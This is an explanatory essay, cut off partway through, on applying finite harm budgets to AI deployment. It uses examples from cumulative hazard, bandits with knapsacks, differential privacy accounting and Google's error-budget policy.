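# Harm budgets for AI deployment: treating acceptable harm as a finite allowance

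## What a harm budget is and how risks add up

A harm budget is a fixed amount of harm or risk that an activity may cause over a stated period. Each instance of the activity uses up part of the budget, and an agreed consequence follows when nothing is left. Several fields already work roughly this way. Fisheries managers close a fishery when boats have landed the season's allowed catch. NASA limits the radiation an astronaut may absorb over a career. Some software companies stop adding features to an online service after it has been down for too many minutes in a month.

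Safety decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, mostly concern one model at a time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the usual loop in safety risk management, in which the developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards if it is unacceptable, reassesses it, and releases the product once it is acceptable. This loop does not add the risk of one release to the risk of the last. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before release. Should frontier AI deployment have explicit harm budgets that can run out?

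### Harm, risk and hazard

Harm is damage to people or to things they value, such as a death, an injury, stolen savings, or a hospital without power. Risk has several technical meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five, including the unwanted event itself, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. This definition is the most useful for budgeting because it leaves open how to combine the two.

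The most common way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. A 1% chance of 200 injuries has an expected harm of two injuries. Expected harm is only meaningful over a given time span, so *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified horizon. For misuse of AI, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. If attempts double, expected harm doubles, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Expected harm does not distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths from one certain death, though many people would not treat the two alike.

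Hazard is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The idea comes from survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Cumulative hazard, written H, is the sum of hazard over a period, and the probability that the event has happened by the end of that period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) followed 825 women with ovarian cancer. Their hazard of death was high in the first year after diagnosis and lower afterwards. After five years the probability of having died was 71%, which corresponds to an H of about 1.24. H can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. Clark and colleagues suggest reading it as the number of events one would expect per person if the event could repeat.

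### The five parts of a budget

A harm budget needs five parts, and without any one of them nobody can say whether it has run out.

- The unit is what the budget counts: deaths, serious incidents, dollars of damage, or probability. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, contains a warning about units that record only the operator's own costs, such as refunds and fines. Harm to users and bystanders then disappears from the sum. Some harm also lacks an incident to count. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the case for assessing harms that build up through repeated daily use.
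- The size is the total allowance. An operator has an interest in a generous one, as *RADE* points out. The same framework applies its limits to each affected group as well as to the average user, since a tolerable average can hide a group that bears most of the harm.
- The charging rule sets the charge, the amount that a given use, release or incident deducts.
- The period is the time the allowance has to last. A budget of 1,000 harms a year and one of 1,000 harms a decade differ by a factor of ten.
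- The exhaustion rule is the consequence at zero. It might be a halt to new releases, a cut in use or an outside review. Whoever sets the budget has to choose this before the spending starts, because by the time the budget is nearly empty the operator will have strong reasons to prefer something milder.

### Budget, threshold, ceiling and price

Three other instruments resemble a harm budget, and a hypothetical deployment shows how they differ. Suppose a chatbot causes serious harm once in every 10 million conversations and holds 1 billion conversations a month. We would then expect 100 serious harms a month.

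Low rates do combine with volumes of this order in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzes conversations on Claude.ai, the chatbot service of the AI company Anthropic. At 100 million conversations a day, its rates imply that about 76,000, fewer than one in a thousand, have severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality. This figure counts potential distortion, and the analysis found lower rates of actual disempowerment.

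A threshold limits one decision or one model at a time. Suppose the developer may release any model that causes serious harm in fewer than one in a million conversations. The invented chatbot passes with a tenfold margin, and it would pass by the same margin at 10 billion conversations a month, when it would cause 1,000 serious harms a month. Aviation has similar limits. Koessler and colleagues cite the US standard that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour, a limit that stays the same however many hours airlines fly.

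A threshold stays the same however many systems have already been approved, so five chatbots can each pass it while their harms add up. The problem gets worse when a developer judges a new model only by the risk it adds to what is already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a possible slippery slope toward increasingly dangerous models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls much the same worry "risk creep."

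A ceiling limits the rate of risk but not the total. With a ceiling of 150 serious harms a month, the chatbot may cause 100 a month for as long as it runs. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a monthly risk ceiling for AI companies. Some published "budgets" are really ceilings. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a "failure budget" that measures severity-weighted failures per thousand requests, so the result stays the same if failures and requests both double. Banerjee and Raju use "risk budget" differently, to mean an acceptable level of risk divided among a system's datasets, hardware and models. That level does not shrink as the system is used.

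Under a price, the operator pays for each harm and decides how many to accept. At $50,000 per serious harm, the chatbot's operator would pay $5 million a month, or half a cent per conversation. A company that earns more than that from a conversation will carry on, so the amount of harm a price allows depends on how high it is set. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that severe AI risks can be priced before any disaster, since the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. *RADE*, however, cautions that being able to attach a number to a harm does not make the unit defensible, and its framework keeps severe harms separate from the ones it prices.

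If the chatbot has a budget of 1,000 serious harms a year and causes 100 a month, the budget runs out after ten months, and the exhaustion rule applies for the last two. The budget runs out much sooner if use grows. If use doubles every quarter, the chatbot causes 100 harms a month in the first quarter and 200 a month in the second, for a total of 900 by the end of June. In July the rate rises to 400 a month, so the budget runs out about a week into the month.

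| Instrument | Rule in the example | Steady use | Use doubles every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 harm per million conversations | Passes; 1,200 harms in the year | Passes; 4,500 harms in the year |
| Ceiling | At most 150 harms a month | Never binds; 1,200 harms | Binds from month four; 1,650 harms |
| Price | $50,000 per harm | $60 million; 1,200 harms | $225 million; 4,500 harms |
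| Budget | At most 1,000 harms a year | Runs out after ten months | Runs out early in month seven |

(The harm totals for the price assume that the company pays and does not cut back, and the budget holds the total to 1,000 only if the exhaustion rule stops the harm completely.)

A monthly ceiling can take effect before a budget runs out. Under fast growth, the ceiling of 150 takes effect in month four, when 700 harms are still left in the budget. A ceiling of 83 a month would keep the year's total below 1,000, but it would forbid a company from causing 120 harms in a busy month and 40 in a quiet one, which the budget allows. It would also reset every month for as long as the company stayed in business.

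### How small risks accumulate

Some harms are too rare and too large to track by counting incidents. Suppose a developer makes 20 releases, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. If the releases are independent, the chance that all 20 avoid disaster is 0.999^20, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 1.98%. Adding the 20 individual risks gives 2%, which is close enough for most purposes.

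Adding the risks is a good approximation here only because they are small. Twenty releases at 5% each would add up to 100%, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The sum is too high because it counts futures in which two or more releases would each have caused a disaster more than once.

Unlike probabilities of disaster, the cumulative hazards of successive releases add exactly. Cumulative hazard, H, is minus the natural logarithm of the chance of survival. The chances of surviving successive releases multiply, and the logarithm turns that multiplication into addition. A release with a 5% chance of disaster has an H of about 0.0513. Twenty of them have a total H of about 1.026, which converts back to a 64% chance of disaster (1 − e^(−1.026)). At a 0.1% chance, H is 0.0010005, so a budget in H and a budget in probability are nearly the same while the risks are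 small. The addition is exact even when releases depend on one another, provided that each probability is the chance of disaster given that none has happened so far.

Dependence between releases matters a good deal when each release's probability is estimated separately, without that condition. If 20 releases each carry a 0.1% risk and share a single flaw, so that either all of them would cause the disaster or none would, the total risk is 0.1%. If no two of the disasters could occur together, the total is 2%, which is the highest it can be however the releases are connected. A developer who adds up the probabilities may therefore overestimate the total risk but won't underestimate it, as long as each estimate is sound.

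Risk estimates can be far too low when they treat safeguards as independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three failing is one in a billion. But a single fire or maintenance mistake could disable all three, and in the worst case the true chance is one in a thousand, a million times higher. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that the potential for such common-cause failures is often a substantial part of the risk when a plant's performance falls short. An AI developer could make the same error by counting a model's refusals, an output filter and a monitoring system as three independent barriers, because one prompt may get past all of them.

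Dependence between harmful events also makes them cluster. Expected harms add exactly whether or not the events are connected, so the invented chatbot's average of 100 harms a month could come from a steady trickle or from one faulty update every ten months that harms 1,000 people in a week. The second pattern would use up the yearly budget before anyone had time to react. Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the chance that one underlying cause will produce losses for many policyholders at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, rates this risk as low or manageable for now but likely to grow quickly as businesses come to depend on a few model providers.

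### Counting before or after the event

A risk budget is a harm budget measured in the probability of harm. A release with a 0.1% chance of disaster uses up 0.1 percentage points of the budget on the day of release, even if all goes well. The weakness is that a developer's track record hardly tests its risk estimates. Twenty releases have a 98% chance of passing without a disaster if each carries a 0.1% risk, and still an 82% chance if the risk is ten times higher.

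Ordinary testing does not help much with rare behavior. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1-in-10,000 chance of catching a harm that occurs once in 10 million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the probability that each test question would draw out a harmful answer, even when the model usually refused, and extrapolated from the ten most dangerous questions to much larger sets of questions. When it used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation on 2024 models, but imprecise for tracking a harm budget. With a tenfold error, a budget meant to last ten months could run out in one month or last more than eight years.

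A budget that counts actual harm deducts one unit for each confirmed case, so it depends on detecting harms rather than forecasting them. If the company learns of only half the chatbot's harms, it will have recorded 600 by the end of the year, and the budget of 1,000 will not run out. Chance matters less if the harms are independent, because random variation would then move the date the budget runs out by only about ten days either way.

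Cumulative hazard, H, connects the two kinds of budget because it is also the expected number of events. When H is 0.02, the expected count is 0.02 and the probability of at least one event is 1.98%, so either unit works. The chatbot's H for serious harm is 100 a month, so the probability of at least one harm is practically 100% every month, and only a count can distinguish a bad month from a good one. The budget for a catastrophe that can happen only once has to be in probability, because a count of actual harm stays at zero until it is too late to act.

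## Two mathematical models of a limited allowance: knapsack bandits and differential privacy

An operator with a harm budget has to decide how to spend it, usually without knowing in advance how much good or harm each option will do. Computer scientists study this problem under the name "bandits with knapsacks." Differential privacy sets an allowance for how much a set of published statistics may reveal about any one person. It has mathematically proven rules for adding up the privacy loss from each statistic, and both Apple and the US Census Bureau have used it on real data.

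### Bandits with knapsacks

The classic bandit problem is named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between trying out machines and playing the one that looks best so far. In the knapsack problem, someone has to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) combines the two problems.

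In the knapsack bandit model, a learner has m options and at most T rounds. In each round the learner picks one option, then sees a reward and how much of each limited resource the choice used. Rewards and amounts used all lie between 0 and 1. Each option has a fixed probability distribution of rewards and resource use, which the learner does not know. Every resource has a budget, and the process stops as soon as total use of any resource exceeds its budget. The learner may also skip a round, which earns nothing and uses up only time.

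The original examples are commercial, such as a shop that tries out different prices on a limited stock, but the mathematics also applies when the limited resource is harm.

### The best mix and the shadow price

Suppose a company releases an AI model to 1,000 batches of customers, one batch per round, with a harm budget of 200 units for all the rounds together. In each round it can choose open release, with few restrictions, or gated release, with identity checks and strict filters. Open release yields an average value of 1.0 and an average harm of 0.5 per round. Gated release yields an average value of 0.6 and an average harm of 0.1.

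If the company knew these averages, it could find the best plan with a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. With x open rounds and y gated rounds, the company maximizes x + 0.6y, subject to x + y ≤ 1,000 (the rounds) and 0.5x + 0.1y ≤ 200 (the harm). The best plan is 250 open rounds and 750 gated rounds, which uses up both limits.

| Plan | Open rounds | Gated rounds | Harm | Value |
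|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open only | 400 | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| Gated only | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 600 |
| Best mix | 250 | 750 | 200 | 700 |

Gated release produces six units of value per unit of harm, and open release produces only two. A company that always chose the better ratio would therefore choose gated release every time and finish with half its harm budget unused. But the number of rounds is also limited, and open release produces more value per round.

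Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that no policy can exceed the linear program's value on average, even one designed with full knowledge of the distributions that adapts to the remaining budget. They therefore use that value as the benchmark for a learner that starts with no information about the distributions.

The shadow price of harm is the extra value that one more unit of budget would allow. Switching one round from gated to open release adds 0.4 units of value and 0.4 units of harm, so the shadow price is 1. With a budget of 201, the best mix is 252.5 open and 747.5 gated rounds (the program allows fractions), for a value of 701.

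The same price comes out of a second linear program, called the dual. Its variables are a price p per unit of harm and a price q per round. These must be high enough that neither option is worth more than the resources it uses, which means q + 0.5p ≥ 1 for open release and q + 0.1p ≥ 0.6 for gated. Within those constraints, the dual minimizes the total price of the endowment, 1,000q + 200p. The minimum is 500 + 200 = 700, reached at p = 1 and q = 0.5. This equals the value of the best mix, as the theory of linear programs requires.

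The shadow price depends on the size of the budget. Below 100 units it is 6, because the company cannot use gated release in every round, and one more unit of harm would allow ten more gated rounds, worth 6 in total. Between 100 and 500 units it is 1. Above 500 it is zero, because the company can already release openly in every round.

The example also shows why a regulator might want a budget as well as a price. At a price of 1 per unit of harm, open release nets 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 per round and gated release nets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the company has no reason to prefer either. At 0.9 it would release openly every time and cause 500 units of harm, while at 1.1 it would gate every time and cause 100. A 10% error in the price can therefore result in two and a half times the intended harm, or half of it. Real companies have more than two options, so the jump would probably be less abrupt, but a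 regulator who sets only a price still has to know a lot about the company's business to predict the harm.

### Learning the price while spending

A company that does not know the averages has to learn them while it spends the budget. Badanidiyuru and colleagues give an algorithm that learns the options and the resource prices together:

1. Try each option once, and set the price of every resource to 1.
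2. For each option, compute a confidence interval for its average reward and for its average use of each resource. Take the upper end of the interval for the reward and the lower end for resource use.
3. Multiply each estimated use by the current price of that resource, and add up the results to get the option's estimated cost.
4. Choose the option with the highest ratio of estimated reward to estimated cost.
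5. Multiply the price of each resource by (1 + s)^u, where u is the chosen option's estimated use of it. The step size s is √(ln d / B), for d resources with a budget of B each.
6. Repeat from step 2 until a budget runs out.

The algorithm is called primal-dual because step 4 works on the original problem of choosing options and step 5 on the dual problem of setting prices. (Researchers use related methods to keep a single AI agent's actions within a safety budget.)

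Step 5 steers the company toward the right mix of open and gated rounds. The algorithm treats time as a resource and puts all budgets on the same scale, so in the example each round uses 0.2 of a time budget of 200. The step size is then about 0.059. An open round raises the price of harm by 2.9% and the price of time by 1.2%, so the price of harm rises relative to that of time. A gated round also raises the price of time by 1.2%, but it raises the price of harm by only 0.6%, so the relative price of harm falls. The two changes cancel out when the company gates three rounds for every open one, which is the best mix.

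If outcomes never varied and one trial of each option revealed its average, the company would gate about 160 rounds in a row, because the starting penalty on harm is too high, before settling into the three-to-one pattern. It would finish with about 184 units of harm and a value of about 684, close to the best possible 700.

When the resource is harm, step 2 treats an untested release as about the least harmful that the evidence allows, which is the opposite of what most safety engineers would do. The confidence interval is wide for an option that the learner has rarely tried, so its estimated harm is low and its estimated reward is high. This optimism makes the learner try unfamiliar options, and the resulting data correct the estimates. The budget limits the damage only because no single round can use up more than one unit.

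### How much learning costs

Regret is the gap between the benchmark and the reward that the learner earns on average. Write OPT for the reward of the best policy, m for the number of options and B for the smallest budget. The regret of the primal-dual algorithm is then at most of the order of

√(m·OPT) + OPT·√(m/B),

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual cost of learning in a bandit problem with no budget. The second comes from the budget, and as a share of OPT it is √(m/B). With two options, this share is 1% for a budget of 20,000 units, 10% for 200 and 32% for 20. With a budget of 2 it reaches 100%, and the guarantee is empty. The formula leaves out constants, so these percentages show only how the cost of learning changes with the size of the budget.

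Learning takes up a large share of a small budget because every experiment draws on it. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In their hardest example, all options are equally rewarding, but one uses slightly less of the resource than the rest. The learner has to find that option, and every trial of a worse one uses extra budget. A company choosing between two safeguards with nearly the same rate of harm would be in the same position.

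An algorithm loses less reward while learning when the best plan is clearly better than the alternatives. Flajolet and Jaillet (2015), in *Logarithmic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Knapsacks*, found algorithms whose regret grows only with the logarithm of the budget in several common cases. However, the constant in their bound grows without limit as the gap between the best plan and the alternatives closes.

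### When conditions change

All these results assume that the distributions stay fixed. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) drops that assumption and allows any sequence of rewards and resource use, including one that an opponent chose in advance to make the learner do badly.

One of their examples has a single real option, 1,000 rounds and a budget of 500. Each use of the option takes 1 unit of the budget, and it earns 0.5 in each of the first 500 rounds. In the last 500 rounds it earns either 1 every time or nothing, and the learner cannot tell beforehand which. The learner should save the whole budget for the last 500 rounds if the option will earn 1 in them, and otherwise spend it all in the first 500.

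The best compromise is to spend 400 units in the first half, which earns 200. If the second half is worthless, the total stays at 200, while the best fixed mix, chosen with hindsight, would have earned 250. If the second half is good, the total is 300, compared with 375 for the best fixed mix. The learner earns 80% of this benchmark in both cases, and any other split does worse in one of them.

The loss grows with more elaborate sequences. Immorlica and colleagues prove that the share of the benchmark a learner can guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/log T as the number of rounds T increases, and they give an algorithm that nearly achieves that share. According to the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the algorithm starts from a random guess of how much reward a unit of budget should earn and does well when the guess is close.

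When the budget is a fixed fraction of the number of rounds, the learner is guaranteed at least a constant share of what it could earn with no harm limit. In *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023) guarantee a share equal to the budget per round, which is 200/1,000, or 20%, in the release example. A learner who plays the best option in a fifth of the rounds and idles in the rest will, on average, stay within the budget, because no round uses more than 1 unit of it. For the company, 20% of what it could earn with no harm limit is 200, far below the 600 that gated release alone would earn in stable conditions. The learner therefore still has a guarantee in hostile conditions, but a much weaker one.

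More recent work gets better guarantees by changing the benchmark. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the learner only with strategies that stay close to a given spending schedule. A strategy's distance from the schedule is the largest gap, at any point in time, between its total spending so far and the schedule's. If this distance never exceeds D, regret is of the order of D + √T, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of strategies.

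If one company releases openly in odd weeks and another in even weeks, their total spending never differs by more than about one week's worth. A learner can compete with both with little loss, even though their daily choices differ all the time. If one company spends its whole budget in the first half of the year and the other in the second half, the gap reaches the entire budget, and the loss can again be proportional to the length of the period. A published schedule for a harm budget would therefore make it easier to judge whether an operator had spent the budget well. It would not help if the schedule were wrong, because the comparison excludes every strategy that departs far from it.

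### When the budget refills

In the original model, a budget can only fall. *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem* (Kumar and Kleinberg, 2022) also lets it rise, for example when a shop receives new stock. A learner whose budget drops below 1 has to idle until the budget recovers.

The policy keeps a reserve. When the budget is above the reserve, the learner picks an option that spends more than it restores, and when the budget is below it, the learner picks one that restores more than it spends. The reserve is proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds left, so it starts high enough to make running out unlikely and falls toward zero at the end, when leftover budget has no use. The total loss does not grow with the number of rounds if the learner knows the distributions, and it grows logarithmically if the learner has to discover them. Both results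 require some technical conditions, including that no option leaves the budget unchanged on average.

Refills also help in hostile conditions. If idling restores at least β per round and the initial budget is ρ per round, Bernasconi and colleagues guarantee the learner a share (ρ + β)/(1 + β) of the benchmark's reward. With ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, this is 27%, up from 20% without refills. In *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets*, Chiefari, Stradi and Marchesi (2026) prove the same share against a harder benchmark, the best choice in every round with no budget limit. However, they assume that the learner sees each option's reward and effect on the budget before choosing.

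*Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) concerns an allowance that starts at zero and grows by a fixed amount each round. The learner's total use must never exceed the amount released so far. For the chatbot with 1,000 allowed harms a year, about 83 would become available each month, and unused ones would carry over, which a monthly ceiling would not allow. The company still could not use up the year's allowance by June.

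A refilling budget limits total harm minus refills, so total harm can exceed the initial allowance. If the release example had a refill of 0.1 units per round, a company with an initial budget of 200 units could cause 300 units of harm over 1,000 rounds. A shop restocks so that it can sell more, but someone has to justify each refill of a harm budget, which is a question of policy.

### Assumptions that AI harm breaks

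The learner in these models sees how much of the budget each choice uses at the end of the round, or even earlier. But harm from an AI model may be discovered months later, and some of it will never be traced to the model. Suppose the company in the example releases openly every time and learns of each harm 300 rounds late. The budget runs out in round 400, but the company does not find out until round 700, when the true total is 350. A company could hold back part of the budget for harms not yet discovered, but it would have to estimate how many there are.

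Bounded costs are a strong assumption. Because each round costs at most 1, the B in the regret formula is the number of worst-case rounds that the budget could cover. If a single release could cause 100 units of harm, a budget of 200 covers only two such rounds. With two options, the formula then gives no guarantee, and the final round could exceed the budget by up to 100 units. Averages are also hard to learn when most of the harm comes from rare events. An option that causes 100 units of harm on average once in 1,000 rounds, and otherwise none, has the same average harm as gated release. There is a 37% chance that the event never happens in 1,000 rounds, and the company would then conclude that the option was harmless.

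It is also doubtful that conditions would be stable. Flajolet and Jaillet note that in advertising auctions the assumption of fixed distributions holds only for a short time, but bidders make so many decisions per second that they can still learn a lot before it fails. An AI developer makes far fewer release decisions, and people who misuse its models change their methods in response to its safeguards. The relevant results would then be those for hostile conditions, which give only weak guarantees.

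Finally, the mathematical models assume that the learner can always stop, and that stopping uses none of the budget. This is roughly true of an AI model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not of one whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) the developer has published, because other people can keep running it after the budget is used up. The developer would have to deduct all the future harm from such a release from the budget at the moment of publication.

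The theorems therefore give no guarantees for AI deployment. The shadow price does not depend on most of these assumptions, since it needs only a limited total and options that trade harm against value at different rates. The link between the size of a budget and the value lost while learning also seems likely to hold, and if anything the loss is larger when the assumptions fail.

### Differential privacy

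If a statistical office publishes enough exact figures about a population, someone can combine them to work out facts about individuals. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to the figures. It also measures how much each figure can reveal, so the office can keep a running total and stop publishing when it reaches a set limit.

The measure compares two datasets that differ in one person's record. A procedure is ε-differentially private if no set of results is more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other, so a smaller ε means more privacy. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) uses the common version with a second number, δ, which is roughly the probability that the privacy loss is much worse than ε.

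Suppose a survey asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question, and each person secretly randomizes the answer, telling the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, people tell the truth 73% of the time. Someone who thought yes and no equally likely for a given person can be at most 73% sure of the true answer after seeing the reply. At ε = 0.1 the figure is 52.5%, so the reply reveals almost nothing. At ε = 16, people lie in about one of every 9 million replies.

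For counts, the office can add random noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve. With ε = 0.1, the published count is off by 10 people on average. That error hardly matters for a city of 100,000, but it could make the count for a street with 30 residents useless. A larger privacy budget allows more accurate counts, much as a larger harm budget allows more value in the release example.

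### Adding up the charges

Composition theorems describe how privacy loss accumulates over many queries. In the basic theorem the losses add up, so a query with ε = 0.3 followed by one with ε = 0.5 gives a total privacy loss of at most 0.8. This holds even if an attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. The theorem resembles the rule that the probability of at least one of several disasters is at most the sum of their individual probabilities.

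When there are many small queries, the sum is too pessimistic. Some noisy answers happen to point toward the truth about a person and others away from it, so part of the loss cancels out. The advanced composition theorem takes advantage of this. For k queries with a loss of ε each, the total is at most

ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)),

except with probability δ. A thousand queries at ε = 0.01 cost 10 under the basic theorem. Under the advanced theorem they cost about 1.8, with a one-in-a-million chance of a larger loss. For ten queries at ε = 0.1 the advanced formula gives a worse figure than simple addition, so it is useful only when the queries are numerous and small.

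The accounting works because the office itself sets how much of the privacy budget each answer uses. It decides how much noise to add, and a proof derives ε from that noise regardless of what an attacker knows. Later use of the published answer cannot increase the privacy loss unless someone goes back to the original data. An AI developer has no comparable control over harm. It can decide how many people get access to a model, but it has to estimate the harm per user, and later events can make that estimate badly wrong.

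### Filters and odometers

The standard composition theorems require the number of queries and the ε of each to be fixed before the first answer. In practice, analysts don't work this way. Rogers and colleagues give the example of an analyst who keeps asking new questions until a noisy answer exceeds some value. The number of queries then depends on the answers, so no limit on the total loss is guaranteed in advance. A developer who decides on the next release after seeing how the last one went spends a harm budget in the same adaptive way.

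They define two tools for this situation. A privacy filter starts with a fixed budget. After each query it signals whether to continue or halt, and it almost always signals a halt before the loss exceeds the budget. A privacy odometer has no fixed budget and only reports an upper limit on the loss so far. In harm-budget terms, only the filter has an exhaustion rule.

With basic composition, both filters and odometers can validly add up privacy losses as they occur. *DDUO* (2021), which tracks privacy loss while a program runs, relies on this, so letting the analyst choose each ε along the way adds no privacy loss beyond the sum. Rogers and colleagues prove that an analyst cannot simply put the realized losses into the advanced composition formula. They construct a filter that works with somewhat worse constants and show that any odometer must sometimes give a looser limit than the filter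 does.

So a fixed total, set in advance, allows tighter accounting than a running tally. The difference is small in practice, since the extra factor for the paper's odometer is at most √(log log n) for a dataset of n people, or about 2 for a billion people. A stronger reason to prefer a filter is that it stops the queries, while an odometer leaves the decision to stop to someone who may want to continue.

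### Choosing the size of a privacy budget

None of these theorems determines how large ε should be. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) point out in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* that theorists usually treat it as a social choice.

In June 2021, a committee of senior Census Bureau officials set ε at 19.61 for the 2020 US census data that states use to redraw electoral districts, with 17.14 for the figures on people and 2.47 for those on housing. A test version published that April had used 12.2. The committee raised the budget after hearing from data users, many of whom wanted more accurate figures for small areas and groups.

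Taken alone, a budget of 19.61 guarantees little privacy, since e^19.61 is more than 300 million. The bureau spread it over many tables and several levels of geography, so each published figure carried much more noise than the total suggests. But the budget grew when users who needed accurate data asked for more accuracy. Users can see an inaccurate count and complain, whereas someone whose privacy suffers may never find out. A harm budget for AI could come under similar pressure, because customers notice a restricted product more easily than the public notices a small added risk.

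The Census Bureau published its ε, but when Apple began collecting data with differential privacy in 2016, it did not disclose its ε or how it managed the budget. Tang and colleagues worked these out from the software on Mac computers by decompiling the code, tracing it as it ran, and changing settings to see what happened. They also found a database on each computer recording the remaining privacy budget for each type of data.

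Each item that a computer sent to Apple had an ε of 1 or 2, in line with values common in the research literature. But the settings allowed a computer to send two new words at 2 each, one emoji at 1, ten links into apps at 1 each and one search item at 1 every day, for a daily total of 16. Because the budget renewed daily, the possible loss could reach 480 after 30 days and would keep growing for as long as the user took part.

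These are worst-case sums, and Apple had other protections. It said that it attached no identifiers to the data and periodically deleted it from its servers. But those measures require users to trust Apple, and differential privacy on the user's own computer is supposed to remove that need. Because Apple's "budget" reset daily, it limited only the rate of privacy loss, and the small ε on each item did not indicate the total. Tang and colleagues urged Apple to publish its settings, give users some control over them, and limit the loss over a device's lifetime as well as per day.

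## Error budgets in software operations

Google uses error budgets to run its online services. An error budget counts failures that have already happened, whereas a privacy budget limits what could leak in the worst case. Error budgets come with a written policy for when the allowance runs out, and several recent papers try to apply them to AI.

### The conflict it was meant to settle

*Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping online services running), describes a conflict between developers and operators. Google judges developers largely by how fast they ship features, so they want to release code quickly. It judges operators by how reliably the service runs, so they resist changes, which cause roughly 70% of outages according to *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018). Teams usually reached an informal balance, but nobody could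 show that it reflected more than the engineers' negotiating skills.

An error budget gives developers and operations teams a shared number to work from. Product managers set a service-level objective (SLO), a target such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully, and the error budget is the remaining 0.1%. An automatic monitoring system, independent of both teams, measures how much of the budget is left, and developers may release new code until it runs out.

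A 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of complete failure in 30 days (43,200 minutes). Each extra nine divides the allowance by ten, which leaves about 4.3 minutes at 99.99% and 26 seconds at 99.999%. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always running. In Thurgood's example, a service with a 99.9% target and 1 million requests in four weeks may have 1,000 errors.

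At 10 million requests, the same service may have 10,000 errors, so this budget, like a threshold, does not limit the total number of errors. This is reasonable for outages because each customer still sees the same failure rate.

Google also treats the reliability target as a maximum. A person with a 99% reliable phone cannot tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% reliable one, so a team that far exceeds its target has wasted chances to add features. This reasoning does not apply to harm, because an unused harm budget means fewer people got hurt.

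### Google's example policy

Thurgood's policy covers an invented game service. If the service has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the service is back within its target. The only exceptions are security fixes and fixes for P0 bugs, the highest priority, for which everyone drops other work.

Because the four-week window moves forward every day, old failures drop out of it and the budget refills. A complete outage of 41 minutes would exceed the four-week allowance of 40.3 minutes, and the freeze could then last four weeks. The service could have another such outage soon afterwards, and no rule limits its total downtime over its lifetime.

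The freeze applies whatever used up the budget, but the cause determines what the developers work on during it. They must work on reliability if the cause was their own bug or procedural error, but they may keep building features if it was a company-wide network problem or a service run by another team that has frozen its own releases.

If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must hold a postmortem, a review of what went wrong, even if budget remains. For the service with 1 million requests, the threshold is 200 errors. The postmortem must produce at least one P0 (highest-priority) task that addresses the root cause. If one type of outage uses more than 20% of the budget over a quarter, the team must put a P0 item in its plan for the next quarter. Disagreements about the calculation or the required actions go to the chief technology officer.

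According to Google, developers who see the budget running low ask for more testing themselves, because they don't want to stall their launch. This works only if the operators have the authority to stop launches. A team that has trouble launching features may loosen the target, which enlarges the budget. So the company that spends the budget also sets its size and settles disputes about it.

### Burn-rate alerts

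A freeze starts only after the failures have happened, so Google also tracks how fast a service is using up its budget. The burn rate is this speed divided by the speed that would use up the budget exactly at the end of the period. At a burn rate of 1, a 30-day budget lasts 30 days, and at a burn rate of 10 it lasts three days.

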